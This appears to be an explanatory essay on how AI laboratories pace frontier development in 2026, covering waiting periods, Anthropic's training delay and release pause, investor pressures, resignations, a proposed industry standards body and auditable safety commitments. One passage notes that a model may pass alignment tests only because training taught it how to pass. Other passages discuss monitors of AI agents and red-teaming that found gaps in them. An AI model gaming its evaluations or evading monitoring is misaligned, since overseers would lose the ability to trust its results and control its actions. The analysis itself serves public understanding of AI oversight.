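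time lost = w × (1 − 1/k)

Suppose that the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. This number is invented, and the real one is hard to measure.

| Waiting period | Time lost per model | Time lost over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.7 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 180 days |

The table uses six models because *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes six more generations in its criticism of the plan. Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

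The criticism is fair if the purpose is to delay dangerous AI. A short wait could still help find problems before a model influences its successor. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, so two weeks would be a real improvement, though not long enough to understand how a large model works.

The difference between the two waiting periods gives a rough idea of how much restraint depends on rivals. Acting alone, Anthropic adopted a wait 16 to 23 percent as long as the one its chief executive recommended for everyone. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to investors and the need to keep pace with other laboratories. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

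Anthropic's other measures set it back more. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if the work was not finished by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points at the older rate and 3.1 at the rate between Astra and Fable 5.2. A laboratory that lost that much could fall clearly behind an equal rival but still catch up.

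Anthropic also moved staff from capability research to safety. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that dozens had already moved and more than 100 others were moving, including some of the company's most senior researchers. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that block misuse.

This pause is a harder test of restraint than the April pause on Claude Mythos Preview, when Anthropic seemed to be well ahead. In November, OpenAI had just matched Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model, so it probably had something better to sell eventually. But it had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, and a company does not usually need to replace its best product that soon. The pause will be stronger evidence of restraint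 if it lasts after a competitor takes the lead.

### Investors and the American lead

Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI expansion to exceed $7 trillion over five years, according to Mills, who argues that laboratories will have to outpace their competitors to profit from it. In the spring, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in the same week that it called for a plan to pause AI development if society could not cope (The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

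In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf doubts that a company like Anthropic should decide how fast the industry moves. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company can also gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. This is a good reason to let somebody else set the limits, but it doesn't mean that slowing down is wrong.

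Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each. The price later dipped below that, but it was up about 8 percent, at $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delays. This suggests that shareholders did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence because many things move a share price. They may have thought the delay would prevent a costly accident, or that it was too short to matter.

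OpenAI gave up more in one respect, saying in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company without public shareholders is somewhat freer to delay a product, although its private investors also expect a return.

Other executives opposed slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that even a month's delay could erode the American lead over China. If China keeps the same pace, each month of delay does shorten the lead by a month. But the best estimates of that lead in the middle of 2026 were four to eight months, so the United States would still be ahead after a one-month delay. The argument is much stronger against a slowdown of a year, or against many short delays that add up to a year.

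Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, called predictions of disaster "irresponsible" and unscientific. Nvidia would lose sales if laboratories built fewer or smaller models. Neither Huang's interest in sales nor Amodei's interest in a lead makes him wrong about the risk.

Mowshowitz suggests that competition is not the only obstacle to slowing down. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, he argues that even Anthropic spends less on safety than would be best for its own business over the next 3 to 12 months, because slowing down is hard even when it would benefit the company. If so, better management could achieve some restraint without an agreement between rivals. Anthropic's reports offer some support for this, since the company found that people checking its training tasks had dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms. Fixing that would help Anthropic whatever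 its rivals did.

### People who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A few days later Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. Both warnings appear in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..."). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

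Coxon and Chughtai gave up well-paid jobs or had already left them, so they had little financial reason to exaggerate. They are good witnesses to how worried some researchers are, and their careers gave them a view of several laboratories. But their warnings are mainly about how dangerous AI is, and someone can think a company is taking an unacceptable risk even if it follows all its own rules and nobody overrules its safety staff.

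Robinson's complaint bears more directly on whether risk management works, because the person in charge of safety reports should see what the tests found before a release. OpenAI's reply is partly true, since it had paused some training in the summer. But a company can slow down after an incident and still have a culture that discourages people from raising concerns earlier. The most useful evidence would be a record of a particular release that shows what the safety staff advised and why the leaders accepted or rejected it.

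In November, Axios reported that some staff thought unreleased models were unsafe to release. A company may be holding a model back because its staff think it is unsafe, as Anthropic's pause on releases might suggest, so the report alone does not show that companies have put competition ahead of safety. There would be much stronger evidence of that if a company released such a model without fixing the problems its staff had identified.

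### A standards body without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to create an organisation that would set safety standards for all three. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American body should test the most powerful models before the public could use them. He expected the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire excellent researchers and buy a lot of computing power.

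His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds to regulate brokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA's work. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them, so its rules are much harder to escape than those of an ordinary club.

The three companies are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The lack of oversight makes the body quicker to set up but removes much of what makes FINRA effective. A company that expects to fail a test could leave, and one that never joined could sell its products without being tested, unless a law or contract binds them.

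Suppose the body requires a safeguard that delays each model by two months. If all three companies comply, none gains on the others, but a company that leaves gains a two-month advantage over the two that stay, which gives them a reason to leave as well. To keep companies from leaving, membership would have to be worth more than that advantage, perhaps because large customers or insurers insisted on it.

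Smaller companies have the opposite worry. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and asked whose interests their rules would protect. A test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for Google but could keep a small developer out of the market. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would reduce this problem, and government supervision would reduce it further. Pachocki and Amodei both want governments to have a role.

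### What an auditor could check

Embedded evaluators and a standards body can check a company's behaviour only against commitments that are specific enough to test. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an investigation of the Hugging Face incident for the non-profit evaluator METR, thinks such commitments do not yet exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure that danger. A model may do well on a test of alignment only because training taught it how to pass.

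An auditor can check little in a promise to "monitor dangerous activity", for example, but can check a promise that a monitor will examine every training run in which a model can use the internet and will catch at least 90 percent of planted attacks. Still, nobody yet knows whether 90 percent would be enough, or whether planted attacks resemble the ones a model would try.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Laboratories rarely share details privately with competitors, so they learn from one another mainly through publication. Publishing more evidence would also let independent scientists, who do not profit from faster development, judge whether a company's or evaluator's conclusions are sensible. This independent check matters because, as Mills reports, critics worry about close ties between some evaluators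 and the industry.

METR's investigation of OpenAI shows that outsiders can be useful before anyone has agreed on a full standard. In October, METR's "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. Cotra's objection applies more to deciding when a model is safe enough, which a limit on the pace of development would require.

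Another proposal would reduce the incentive to race by requiring any laboratory that began using a new model internally to let researchers at rival laboratories use it too. The laboratory could then no longer use its best model as a private tool for building a better one, so it would have less reason to automate its own research.

In an invented example, two laboratories each do one month's worth of research per month until the first builds a model that doubles its speed. Six months later, the first has done 12 months' worth of research and the second has done six, for a total of 18. If they share the model, both do 12, so the first gains no lead but the total rises to 24. Sharing slows the race only if it discourages the first laboratory from building the model, or at least from building it so soon.

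The rule might not discourage the laboratory enough, because a model that is good at AI research is usually good at programming, which customers pay for. A regulator would also have to make sure companies shared their real internal models, at a reasonable price, rather than weaker copies. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese companies could keep their own models private.

Sharing could also improve safety by letting researchers at other companies test a model that otherwise only its developer can use. But to learn more than its behaviour reveals, they would need its full chain of thought or access to its internal activity, and a company would be reluctant to give a competitor either.
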